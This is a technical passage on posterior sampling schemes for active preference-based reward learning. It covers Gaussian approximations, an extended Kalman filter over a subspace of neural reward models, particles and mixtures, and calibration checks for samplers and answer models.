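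In the 2024 simulations, each method was tested on 100 random reward functions with simulated people who never made mistakes. The tests ran for 60 queries, or 90 in the lunar lander. The determinantal method learned fastest in every task except the lunar lander, where successive elimination was fastest. In the study with ten people, 70 queries were enough for sensible driving and 100 for tossing.

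The sequel also compared the methods over the first four minutes of computing, when the one-at-a-time method asks roughly six driving queries and the batch method more than 70. If people also need ten seconds to watch and answer each query, the batch method's advantage shrinks from about eleven times as many queries to three and a half times as many.

For linear rewards, faster scoring has made this trade-off mostly unnecessary. Batches still make sense when several people with similar preferences answer at once or when trajectories are slow to produce. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and increasing their size, since early answers change the best next question more than later ones do.

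### What a Gaussian loses

The posterior isn't Gaussian, so a Gaussian can only approximate it. The approximation needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, which for four features is 14 distinct numbers. It never degenerates, and drawing any number of samples from it requires no burn-in or thinning.

One way to fit a Gaussian to the posterior is to use the mean and covariance of Metropolis samples. This gives the closest Gaussian in KL divergence, but requires drawing the samples first. The Laplace approximation puts the mean at the posterior's peak and derives the covariance from the curvature there. Expectation propagation replaces each answer's likelihood with a Gaussian factor and refines the factors in turn. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) describes expectation propagation as more accurate but slower than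 Laplace, and chooses Laplace for its speed.

The Laplace approximation works poorly with a uniform prior on the unit ball. After one answer, the log posterior curves only along $\psi$, so the fitted variance is infinite in every other direction. When the peak is on the surface of the ball, the curvature there is a poor measure of the posterior's width. Replacing the uniform prior with a Gaussian of variance $1/(d+2)$ per weight, which matches the uniform prior's variance, solves both problems. With four features, about 20% of the Gaussian's probability lies outside the ball.

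Even the best-fitting Gaussian can have the wrong shape. Suppose there are four features, the prior is uniform, and one decisive answer rules out half of the ball, leaving the other half as the posterior. A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance would put 6.7% of its samples in the half that the answer ruled out, so the software would score queries partly on excluded weight vectors. If the peak lies inside the ball, this error shrinks as answers accumulate, because the posterior becomes closer to Gaussian.

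Bıyık and colleagues used the approximation for a reward that isn't linear in its features. They modelled the reward as a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. Their robot played a version of mini-golf with eight targets, which people could rank in any order. A linear reward would need features such as the distance to every target, but the Gaussian process needed only the speed and angle of the shot.

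Sampling is much less convenient when the reward is a Gaussian process. With a linear reward, the software draws the weights once and uses them for every trajectory in the pool. A Gaussian process has no fixed set of weights, so the software would have to sample new reward values for each trajectory, and the information gain is computed from a formula instead. The calculation also involves inverting a matrix with two rows per answer, which takes on the order of $300^3$, or 27 million, operations after 150 answers.

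### A Gaussian edited feature by feature

In the most recent robotics paper here, from October 2026, Merker and colleagues use a Gaussian because it is easy to edit. They address the problem that people teach some features better than others. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from a person nearby. The posterior from these demonstrations can be confidently wrong about the neglected feature.

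The robot first sorts the features into three groups. It uses an earlier method from the same research group to find relevant features that were poorly taught, based on how the demonstrations vary, and polls a language model ten times on whether each feature matters for the task. It then draws Metropolis samples from the demonstration posterior, fits a Gaussian to them, and edits each group of features.

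- For well-taught features, it keeps the fitted mean and covariance.
- For poorly taught features, it sets the mean to zero and makes the density flat.
- For irrelevant features, it sets the mean to zero and concentrates the density there, more tightly the more votes call the feature irrelevant.

Suppose a driver who was careless about room gives demonstrations that yield a mean weight of 0.6 on speed and −0.2 on room, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the passenger's true weight on room is 0.5, it lies seven standard deviations from the fitted mean, and moving the mean there would take many answers. After the edit, the speed weight is still close to 0.6, but the room weight can be anything that fits in the unit ball, roughly from −0.8 to 0.8. Queries with high information gain will then mostly be about room.

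The flat part has no finite variance, so the edited density is a valid distribution only because it is restricted to the unit ball. The software can't draw from it with an ordinary Gaussian generator. The Gaussian is therefore a way to write down the prior here, and the software still has to sample the posterior, which it did again after every response in the study with people.

#### Results in simulation

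The simulations had two scenes, a utensil near a stove and a coffee cup near a laptop, each with four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. Varying which features were neglected gives 20 configurations across the two scenes. The robot then asked preference queries, and the researchers measured the true reward of the 20 test trajectories the robot ranked highest.

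Compared with standard active learning, which starts from the unedited demonstration posterior, the edited prior gave 13.0% more reward after 5 queries and 11.3% more after 10, averaged over all configurations. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove scene when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction of the utensil. This is the maximum over many configurations and query counts, with five random seeds each, so the averages better indicate what a designer should expect.

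The fitted Gaussian without any edits did worse than the original posterior, which is the most important comparison for choosing a scheme. The improvement therefore came from the edits, which more than made up for the loss from using a Gaussian. A version that only pushed the irrelevant weights towards zero, leaving the rest of the demonstration likelihood unchanged, beat the standard method but not the full one. Removing the misleading information about neglected features seems to account for much of the gain.

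This is a reason not to replace a sampled posterior with a Gaussian merely to save time. The loss appeared with eight features and few answers, a setting in which sampling takes little compute and the posterior is still far from Gaussian.

The edits can also discard good information. When the software misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, the robot started with a lower reward until answers to the queries replaced the lost information.

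#### The study with people

Twelve people took part in a study with the coffee scene. Each worked with all four combinations of an edited or unedited prior, with or without an explanation of which feature the robot was unsure about, and did two tasks of ten queries per combination. After ten queries, the edited prior and the explanation each gave a higher reward ($p<0.001$ for both), and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest ($p=0.002$). Neither was clearly better than the other when used alone.

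The explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced the participants' workload. The edited prior had no measurable effect on workload, so the more useful questions weren't noticeably harder. Participants did not significantly prefer any of the four combinations.

The study tested less than the full system. All participants pursued the same four stated goals, so the researchers could measure success against a known reward, but the robot didn't have to learn anyone's own preferences. The demonstrations were simulated, and the software was given the features they neglected. The study does show that sampling the posterior after every answer is practical with eight features while a person waits.

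A real Franka arm also used the learned rewards to carry a knife past a stove and a model of a cat. After ten simulated answers with the standard method, the arm still carried the knife too close to whichever of the two the demonstrations had neglected. With the edited prior, it kept clear of both.

### Neural reward models

With a neural reward model, the sampling itself takes much more computation. A small network with two layers of 64 units has about 5,400 parameters when the robot's state has 17 numbers. Evaluating one answer means running the network on every state of both trajectories, which takes hundreds of thousands of multiplications instead of four. A random walk also needs far more steps in 5,400 dimensions.

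*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Bıyık, September 2026) presents PreferenceEKF, which keeps a Gaussian over a small subspace of the parameters instead of running a Markov chain. It updates the Gaussian with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm long used to track moving objects from noisy measurements.

#### One update of the filter

Let the current Gaussian have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Let $\hat y$ be the probability of answer A at the mean, and $h$ the gradient of that probability with respect to the weights. With $y=1$ for answer A and $y=0$ for B, the filter computes

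$$k=\frac{\Sigma h}{h^{\mathsf T}\Sigma h+r},\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu+k\,(y-\hat y),\qquad \Sigma\leftarrow\Sigma-k\,h^{\mathsf T}\Sigma,$$

where $r$ is the assumed variance of the noise in an answer. The update treats the logistic curve as a straight line near $\mu$ and the noise as Gaussian. It needs only the newest answer, so its cost doesn't grow with $n$.

The same equations work for a linear reward, where $h=\hat y(1-\hat y)\psi$. In the two-feature running example, a uniform prior on the disc has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The person answers A to the query $\psi=(2,-2)$. Here are the results along the direction of $\psi$.

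| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Filter with $r=0.25$ | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Filter with $r=0.07$ | 0.45 | 0.30 |

An answer with probability $\hat y$ has variance $\hat y(1-\hat y)$, which is 0.25 for a toss-up. Setting the filter's noise variance $r$ to this value brings it close to the exact posterior. Zhou and Bıyık use a constant 0.07, which is right for answers predicted with about 92% confidence. In this example, that constant makes the filter's posterior far too narrow after one answer. The paper uses different networks and priors, but it reports that performance is sensitive to all the noise settings and that a small $r$ with a wide prior leads to overfitting. Setting $r=\hat y(1-\hat y)$ at each answer would remove one parameter to tune.

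#### The subspace

A covariance matrix for 5,400 parameters has 29 million entries. PreferenceEKF instead writes the network's parameters as $\theta=\theta_*+Az$, where $\theta_*$ is a fixed starting network, $A$ is a fixed matrix, and $z$ has 200 entries. The filter estimates only $z$, so its covariance matrix has 40,000 entries.

To construct $A$, the software trains a network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 steps, discards the first 20 versions of its parameters, then keeps every other one. The 200 directions come from a decomposition of these 200 versions. Random directions also work and need no initial comparisons, but they need more dimensions to perform as well. To sample a reward model, the software draws $z$ from the Gaussian and computes $\theta$.

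#### Accuracy and time

Zhou and Bıyık compared PreferenceEKF with four other methods on 12 simulated control tasks, using 60 queries, 12 random seeds and simulated answers. The other methods were an ensemble of five networks, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a single network), a Laplace approximation and a Markov chain over the last layer only. They mainly measured how well the models predicted held-out answers during learning.

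PreferenceEKF predicted answers significantly better than the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods ($p<0.001$ for each). It was about as accurate as the last-layer Markov chain, with no clear advantage ($p=0.064$). The filter's main benefit was speed. It learned in 12.1 minutes, compared with 354.6 for the Laplace method and 780.2 for the Markov chain, and was about five times as fast as the ensemble.

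Scoring took only a small part of the time in the same experiments. PreferenceEKF took 9.9 minutes with random queries, which need no scoring. Scoring a pool of 150,000 candidate queries therefore added about two seconds per query asked. For the Laplace method, scoring made almost no difference to a total of nearly six hours. The operation count for linear rewards gave the opposite result, partly because graphics cards score many queries at once while training and Markov chains proceed step by step.

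The time comparison gives the filter one advantage, because the other methods retrained on all the answers after every query. When Zhou and Bıyık cut the other methods' training to match the filter's computation, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods failed to learn. The last-layer Markov chain still predicted well but remained slower than the filter.

More posterior samples barely improved PreferenceEKF's predictions. Its final log-likelihood was −0.220 with 5 sampled models, −0.255 with 100 and −0.223 with 150, where values closer to zero are better. The ensemble improved from −0.518 with 5 networks to −0.308 with 100, so the filter did better with 5 samples than the ensemble did with 100 trained networks. (These figures come from three seeds.)

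Choosing queries by information gain gave PreferenceEKF no clear advantage over random queries ($p=0.077$), although the ensemble benefited a lot from active queries. The filter may already learn so much from random queries that active selection can add little, or its Gaussian may describe the uncertainty too crudely to rank queries well. The experiments don't distinguish these explanations. A designer who adopts the filter should compare active queries with random ones before spending time on scoring.

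Better predictions also didn't lead to better robot behaviour. Policies trained on the rewards from the different methods performed about equally well.

### When the posterior has several peaks

A Gaussian has only one peak. This is not a problem when the reward is linear, the answers follow a logistic model and the prior is uniform, because the posterior then also has only one peak.

A second peak can come from the prior. Suppose half of a car's earlier passengers had weights near (0.9, 0.1) and the other half near (0.1, 0.9). A single Gaussian fitted to them has its mean at (0.5, 0.5), which is far from all of their weights. A mixture of two Gaussians can represent both groups. After each answer, the software updates each Gaussian separately and multiplies its share by the probability of the answer under that Gaussian. If a new passenger answers A to $\psi=(2,-2)$, the share of the group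 that values speed goes from 50% to about 83%.

Particles can represent any number of peaks, even if the designer doesn't know where they are. But enough particles must start near each peak, which is realistic only when there are few features.

Neural networks are a harder case because their posteriors can have many peaks. Zhou and Bıyık designed PreferenceEKF for one person's preferences. When they used answers collected from many people, none of the five methods predicted well or benefited from active queries. They suggest particle filters as one way to represent several peaks, with some loss of speed.

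When answers are pooled from several people, the model has to allow for differences between them, for example by giving each person a separate weight vector or an unknown group. The posterior then has separate peaks for particles to represent. If every answer instead depends on the same linear reward, the posterior has a single peak at a compromise between the groups, and switching to particles, or adding more of them, would only describe this compromise more accurately.

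### A guide to choosing

The limits in this table are rough and assume that one person answers one query at a time. If several people answer at once, or if trajectories take a long time to produce, any of the schemes can work with a batch of queries.

| Reward model | Answers | Acceptable wait | Posterior shape | Scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, up to about 10 features | Up to a few hundred | A second or more | One peak | New samples after every answer, started from the old ones |
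| Linear, up to about 10 features | More than about 20 | Under 0.1 seconds | One peak | Reweighting with stored score tables, and moves when the effective sample size is low |
| Linear, dozens of features | Fewer than a few per feature | Seconds | One-sided, or cut off by the unit ball | New chain, preferably hit-and-run or adaptive Metropolis |
| Linear, dozens of features | Many per feature | Under 0.1 seconds | One peak well inside the ball | Gaussian from the peak and curvature |
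| Linear, up to about 5 features | Any number | A second | Several peaks in unknown places | Particles drawn from the prior, with moves |
| Linear, more than about 5 features | Any number | A second | A few peaks known in advance | Mixture of Gaussians |
| Neural, thousands of parameters | Tens | Seconds | One peak is an acceptable approximation | Kalman filter in a subspace |
| Neural, thousands of parameters | Tens | Minutes | Not Gaussian in the last layer | Markov chain over the last layer |

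## Checking the samples and the answer model

If a robot learns the wrong reward weights, either its sampler is faulty or its answer model doesn't describe the person. A designer can test the sampler with simulated answers, so it makes sense to do that first. Otherwise a bug in the sampler may look like odd behaviour by the person.

### Checks on a chain

The cheapest checks use the chain's own output. A trace plot shows one quantity, such as the weight on speed, against the step number.

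| Check | Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trace plot | Long flat stretches | Smaller steps |
| Trace plot | Slow wandering | Larger steps, or a proposal shaped like the posterior |
| Trace plot | A trend at the start | Longer burn-in |
| Autocorrelation of the kept points | Neighbours correlated above about 0.1 | Keep fewer points from a longer run |
| Several chains from different starts | $\hat R$ above 1.01 | Longer chains, then a better proposal |

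The last check can reveal problems that no single chain shows. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four chains from widely spread starting points. The software cuts each chain in half and compares the halves. For long chains the statistic is

$$\hat R\approx\sqrt{1+\frac{V}{W}},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the half-chains' means and $W$ is the average variance within a half-chain. If all the halves cover the same distribution, $V$ is tiny and $\hat R$ is close to 1. The limit of 1.01 requires the means to differ by no more than about 0.14 posterior standard deviations. The older limit of 1.1 allowed 0.46.

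Vehtari and colleagues also recommend that the chains together be worth at least 400 independent draws. The two limits are consistent, since four chains split into eight halves worth 50 draws each, and the mean of a half-chain that size is off by about 0.14 standard deviations. A robot that scores queries with 100 samples can't meet this requirement in normal use, but the designer can run the sampler for longer during testing.

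The basic $\hat R$ compares only the chains' means. In one simulation by Vehtari and colleagues, one of the four chains had a third of the others' variance, but $\hat R$ stayed well under 1.1. Their improved version replaces values with ranks and repeats the comparison on distances from the median to expose a chain that is too narrow. For reward weights, I would monitor each weight, the length of $w$ and the log posterior.

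If 100 short chains each supply only their end point, there is no long trace to inspect. The software can instead correlate the chains' starting points with their end points, one weight at a time. A correlation well above 0.2 means that the end points still depend on the starting points and the chains need more steps.

### Checks on particles

For particles, the software should count the distinct weight vectors that survive each resampling and record the acceptance rate of the moves that follow. If few vectors survive, the resampling came too late, and the software should resample earlier or introduce the answer in stages. The steps should be smaller if the acceptance rate is near zero, and usually larger if it is near one.

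Particles can pass these checks, with a high ESS, and still be in the wrong region. Suppose the software mistakenly loads 1,000 particles from the previous passenger, all within about 0.05 of sample c, (0.1, 0.9), and treats them as draws from the uniform prior. The new passenger then answers A five times to queries with $\psi=(2,-2)$. ESS only compares the particles with each other, so it is still about 700. This is above the usual threshold of 500, so the software doesn't repair the particles.

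The predicted probabilities do reveal the problem. Under the particles, the five answers had a joint probability of about 1 in 6,000. Their total surprise, the sum of $-\log_2\bar P(q)$ over the answers, was 12.6 bits. If the particles were right, the expected total would be the entropy of the predictions, about 3.3 bits. The observed total is nearly five standard deviations higher. Keeping a running total takes almost no computation, but a large excess could also come from a wrong answer model.

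### Comparison with a long reference chain

To find out which it is, the designer can record a session's queries and answers and run a very long chain on them, starting from the prior. The sequence has to stay fixed because, if queries were selected separately for each sampler, the two would soon have different data. In the example, the long chain has a mean of about (0.42, −0.42), while the particles' mean is near (0.12, 0.88). Both use the same answer model, so the particles must be wrong.

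Some disagreement is normal because, with 100 independent samples, each mean has a standard error of 0.1 posterior standard deviations and each estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 7%. Differences of more than two or three times these amounts need an explanation. The designer should compare whole covariance matrices, because a set of samples can have the right spread in every weight but miss a correlation between the speed and room weights.

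The samples are used to choose queries, so the comparison should include the top-ranked queries. Scoring the fast sampler's top query on the reference samples is more useful than counting the queries that appear in both top-ten lists, which is too strict because a pool of 500,000 contains many near copies. If the four samples a to d were the reference, a sampler that chose (2, −2) over (2.6, −1.2) would get 0.289 bits instead of 0.320. That loss of about 10% is tolerable, but if the loss is often 50%, the robot needs more samples or longer chains.

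This comparison cannot detect an error in the likelihood function if both samplers call the same function. For example, they will still agree if that function has the sign of $\psi$ reversed.

### Simulation-based calibration

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that needs no reference chain and works for any method that produces posterior samples.

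1. Draw true weights $w^*$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a session, with answers drawn from the answer model at $w^*$.
3. Draw 99 nearly independent samples from the computed posterior.
4. Count how many samples have a smaller weight on speed than $w^*$ does. This is the rank of $w^*$, from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat for 1,000 simulated people and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If everything is correct, all 100 ranks are equally likely because, given the answers, $w^*$ is a draw from the posterior, like the 99 samples. The simulator should be separate code from the sampler, or a shared bug can go unnoticed here too.

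Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 runs per bar, which allows 50 bars for 1,000 people. With random variation alone, 99% of the bars should hold between roughly 9 and 32 runs. A U-shaped histogram means the samples are too narrow, as after a particle collapse, or the chain needs more thinning. A hump in the middle means the samples are too wide, and a slope means they are biased.

Checking the sampler takes more than one simulated person, because a single trial can make a faulty sampler look better than a correct one. A correct 90% interval misses the true weight one time in ten, while one that is far too wide never does.

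The true weights must come from the same prior that the sampler uses. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues drew their simulated people's weights from the surface of the unit ball. With a uniform prior on the whole ball, that set-up would put the length of $w^*$ at the top rank every time, even with a perfect sampler.

#### Which quantities to rank

A sampler that ignores every answer and returns the prior passes a check that ranks only the individual weights, because $w^*$ came from the prior too. To catch this failure, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, also rank quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood of the answers. After 20 informative answers, $w^*$ would almost always give them a higher likelihood than random draws from the prior do, so its rank would cluster at the top.

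They also break ties at random, which matters for the shortcut likelihood, under which many vectors tie at exactly 1.

It is also useful to rank the length of $w$. Two mistakes discussed earlier, the shortcut likelihood and redrawing proposals that leave the ball, both make the samples too short, so the length of $w^*$ would rank too high. Ranking $w\cdot\psi$ for a few random queries helps to detect wrong correlations between weights. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study of decision-making by language models, applies the test and notes that uniform ranks for each parameter are necessary but not sufficient for a correct joint posterior. In that study, the ranks also did not show that the data barely constrained two of the parameters jointly.

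#### Active queries in the test

Active learning seems to break the test, because the queries depend on earlier answers and hence indirectly on $w^*$. In fact it doesn't. The probability of a whole session is

$$p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}g(Q_i\mid\text{earlier queries and answers})\,P(q_i\mid Q_i,w),$$

where $g$ is the query-selection rule. The rule sees only the past, so $g$ does not contain $w$ and cancels when the posterior is normalised. The designer can therefore run the complete loop inside the simulation, including a stopping rule, provided that no part of it has access to $w^*$.

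Running the test once with random queries and once with active ones can help isolate the cause of a failure. If only the active version fails, one possible cause is using the same particles to choose queries and to represent the posterior. Another is that the active queries narrow the posterior faster than the sampler can adapt.

Scoring a pool of 5,000 queries takes about 40 billion multiplications over 1,000 sessions of 20 answers each. The sessions can run in parallel, and even a few dozen will expose a major bug.

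### What alignment measures

Robotics papers usually judge a learner by alignment, the average cosine similarity between the samples and the true weights. Alignment is a reasonable summary of learning in simulation but a poor test of a sampler, because it combines bias and spread in one number.

Suppose the true weights on speed and room are (0.8, 0.6).

- In the first case, every sample is (1, 0). The robot is certain that room doesn't matter.
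- In the second case, half of the samples are (1, 0) and half are (0.28, 0.96). Their mean, (0.64, 0.48), points in exactly the right direction.

Alignment is 0.8 in both cases, but the first robot's samples cluster tightly around a wrong reward, while the second's are spread widely around the true one.

The cosine between the mean sample and the true weights doesn't measure how spread out the samples are, so Mirenzi and Admoni chose the average cosine. Suppose one error-free answer cuts the space at right angles to the true weights. The mean sample then points in the same direction as the true weights, but with four features the average cosine is only 0.42.

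Held-out answers distinguish the two cases. For a query with $\psi=(2,-2)$, the true probability that the person answers A is 0.60. The first set of samples predicts 0.88 and the second predicts 0.54. The average log loss on the person's answers would be 1.34 bits for the first set and 0.98 bits for the second, and the lowest possible value is 0.97 bits.

This measure also works with real people, whose true weights are unknown. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had each participant answer ten random queries that the learner was not trained on. Random queries are better for this than actively chosen ones, because many actively chosen queries are close calls. Ten answers are too few to measure accuracy precisely for one person. Even with 20, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the designer has to combine results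 across people.

#### Alignment and behaviour

A person mostly cares about what the robot does, which alignment doesn't measure. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives the example of a mobile robot that trades path length against jerkiness. Two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both have an alignment of 0.98 with the user's weights of (0.5, 0.5). In one scene the first estimate loses 0.08 units of reward and the second loses 0.52. With a different goal location, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing.

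They then compared random pairs of weight vectors in navigation, driving and drink-serving tasks. The correlation between alignment and the reward of the resulting behaviour averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. In some navigation scenes, an alignment near 0.95 went with less than a quarter of the best achievable reward. (The estimates were random vectors, not the output of a learner, so the correlation along a real learning curve could differ.)

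Alignment can also understate how well the robot performs. In a driving simulation with ten features, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues found an alignment of 0.77 after 20 queries, but the robot's behaviour already earned 97% of the best possible reward.

Reward is an imperfect measure because it depends on the scene. In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's experiments, the correlation between rewards in different scenes averaged 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. A designer should therefore measure reward in several scenes that the robot did not learn from.

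The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. In Mirenzi and Admoni's experiment with 101 people, the robot told its teachers what it had already learned. Messages tailored to correct the teacher's understanding of the robot led to higher final alignment than messages that summarised the robot's average belief. The tailored messages had no clear advantage over the summaries on regret, which is the reward lost through imperfect behaviour. Regret was measured only in the participants' own teaching rounds, which may explain part of the difference.

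A measure that doesn't need $w^*$ would help in such studies. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes one that compares a person's preferences between distributions of trajectories with those that a reward function implies.

### When the sampler is right and the predictions are wrong

As Modrák and colleagues stress, calibration with simulated answers can't reveal a wrong answer model, because the model itself generates those answers. If the sampler passes its tests but its samples predict real held-out answers badly, the problem is in the answer model or the features.

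Asking some queries twice, with the options swapped and other queries in between, helps to find the cause.

| Cause | Repeated queries | Held-out predictions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model overestimates consistency | The person often changes their answer | Overconfident: say, 70% right where the model gave 90% | Fit the noise level |
| A feature is missing | The person repeats their answer | Wrong on a recognisable kind of query | Add the feature |
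| Several people's answers are pooled | Each person repeats their answer, but people disagree | Close to even odds for everyone | Separate weights, or a mixture |

#### One mistaken answer

Overestimating how consistently a passenger answers is most harmful when particles represent the posterior. Suppose 500 particles are near sample a, (0.9, 0.1), and 500 are near c, (0.1, 0.9). The passenger's true weights are a, and the correct temperature is $\beta=1$, so this passenger mistakenly answers B to $\psi=(2,-2)$ about one time in six. The table shows the effect of one such mistake under three answer models.

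| Answer model | $P(B)$ for a | $P(B)$ for c | Expected copies near a after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=5$ | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 0.3 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.168 | 0.832 | 168 |
| $\beta=5$ with a floor of 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.950 | 50 |

Under the overconfident model, multinomial resampling has a 72% chance of removing every particle near *a*. Reweighting on later answers can't bring them back alone. Metropolis moves could, but the distance from *c* to *a* is 1.13, and a few steps scaled to a tight cluster cover only a small part of it.

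Better sampling doesn't solve the whole problem, because the exact posterior is wrong too. Suppose the passenger answers A five times and B once, about what we'd expect from someone with weights a. With $\beta=1$, the best fit has $w\cdot\psi=1.61$, almost exactly the true value of 1.6. With $\beta=5$, it has $w\cdot\psi=0.32$. If the weights must have length 1, they are then about (0.78, 0.62), which describes someone who cares only slightly more about speed than room. So a wrong noise level can bias the direction of the learned weights as well as the confidence.

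The unit ball does contain a better explanation, a vector in the same direction as a but a fifth as long. With four features, however, only 0.1% of draws from the uniform prior are that short.

#### Remedies for overconfidence

The most direct remedy is to fit the noise level. The software can score the recorded answers with, say, $\beta=0.5$, 1, 2 and 4, and keep the value that gives the least total surprise. Alternatively, it can remove the constraint that keeps $w$ in a ball and sample the product $\theta=\beta w$ under a Gaussian prior. The posterior stays log-concave, and the length of $\theta$ represents how consistently the person answers. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) infers a person's noise level and weights together from demonstrations. APReL, by Bıyık and colleagues, lets the user choose which parameters of the answer model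 to fix and which to learn.

Real noise levels can differ greatly from simulated ones. Wilde and colleagues asked people to express the strength of a preference on a slider from −1 to 1. They simulated slider noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but pilot trials with people led them to use 0.35. They suggest the high value may mean their Gaussian noise model is inaccurate.

A floor on the answer probabilities protects against occasional slips, such as pressing the wrong button:

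$$P_\epsilon(A\mid w)=(1-\epsilon)\,P(A\mid w)+\frac{\epsilon}{2}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, every answer has a probability of at least 0.05, so one answer can change the odds between two weight vectors by a factor of at most 19. The drawback is that a query can yield at most 0.71 bits. This probability floor also destroys log-concavity, because it limits the penalty for a vector that badly contradicts an answer. The posterior can then have several peaks, so running several chains is essential.

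*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests robustness to such slips by flipping simulated labels with a fixed probability, and also tests skipped answers. Designers could add the same errors to their own simulations before involving people.

#### Missing features and pooled answers

Fitting the noise level doesn't help much when a feature is missing. If no feature measures harsh braking, the fitted model treats a passenger's firm dislike of it as noise. The designer should look at the held-out queries that the model got most wrong and ask what the rejected trajectories have in common.

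People may also judge trajectories by something other than total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares the usual model with one in which people judge how far a trajectory's decisions fall short of the best available ones. Policies learned with this regret model tended to perform better, including when the preferences were collected from people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that a person would need a perfect estimate of the reward to follow the softmax model perfectly.

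An instruction to the person can also introduce a mismatch. When Merker and colleagues' robot asked people to focus on one feature, its answer model ignored all the others. But one participant was unsure how much to prioritise that feature, and another liked deciding how to balance the features. If other features influenced their answers, the model attributed that influence to the wrong weight.

Suppose two passengers, one with weights a and the other with weights c, each answer the query $\psi=(2,-2)$ many times, and their answers are pooled. Together they choose A half the time, so the best-fitting single weight vector is indifferent between the options, like sample b. It predicts even odds for both passengers, with an average surprise of 1 bit per answer. A separate weight vector for each passenger would reduce this to 0.65 bits. If the answers aren't labeled by passenger, the software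 can fit a mixture of weight vectors. But if each unidentified person gives only one two-option answer, no amount of data can distinguish two groups with opposite tastes from a single group that answers at random.
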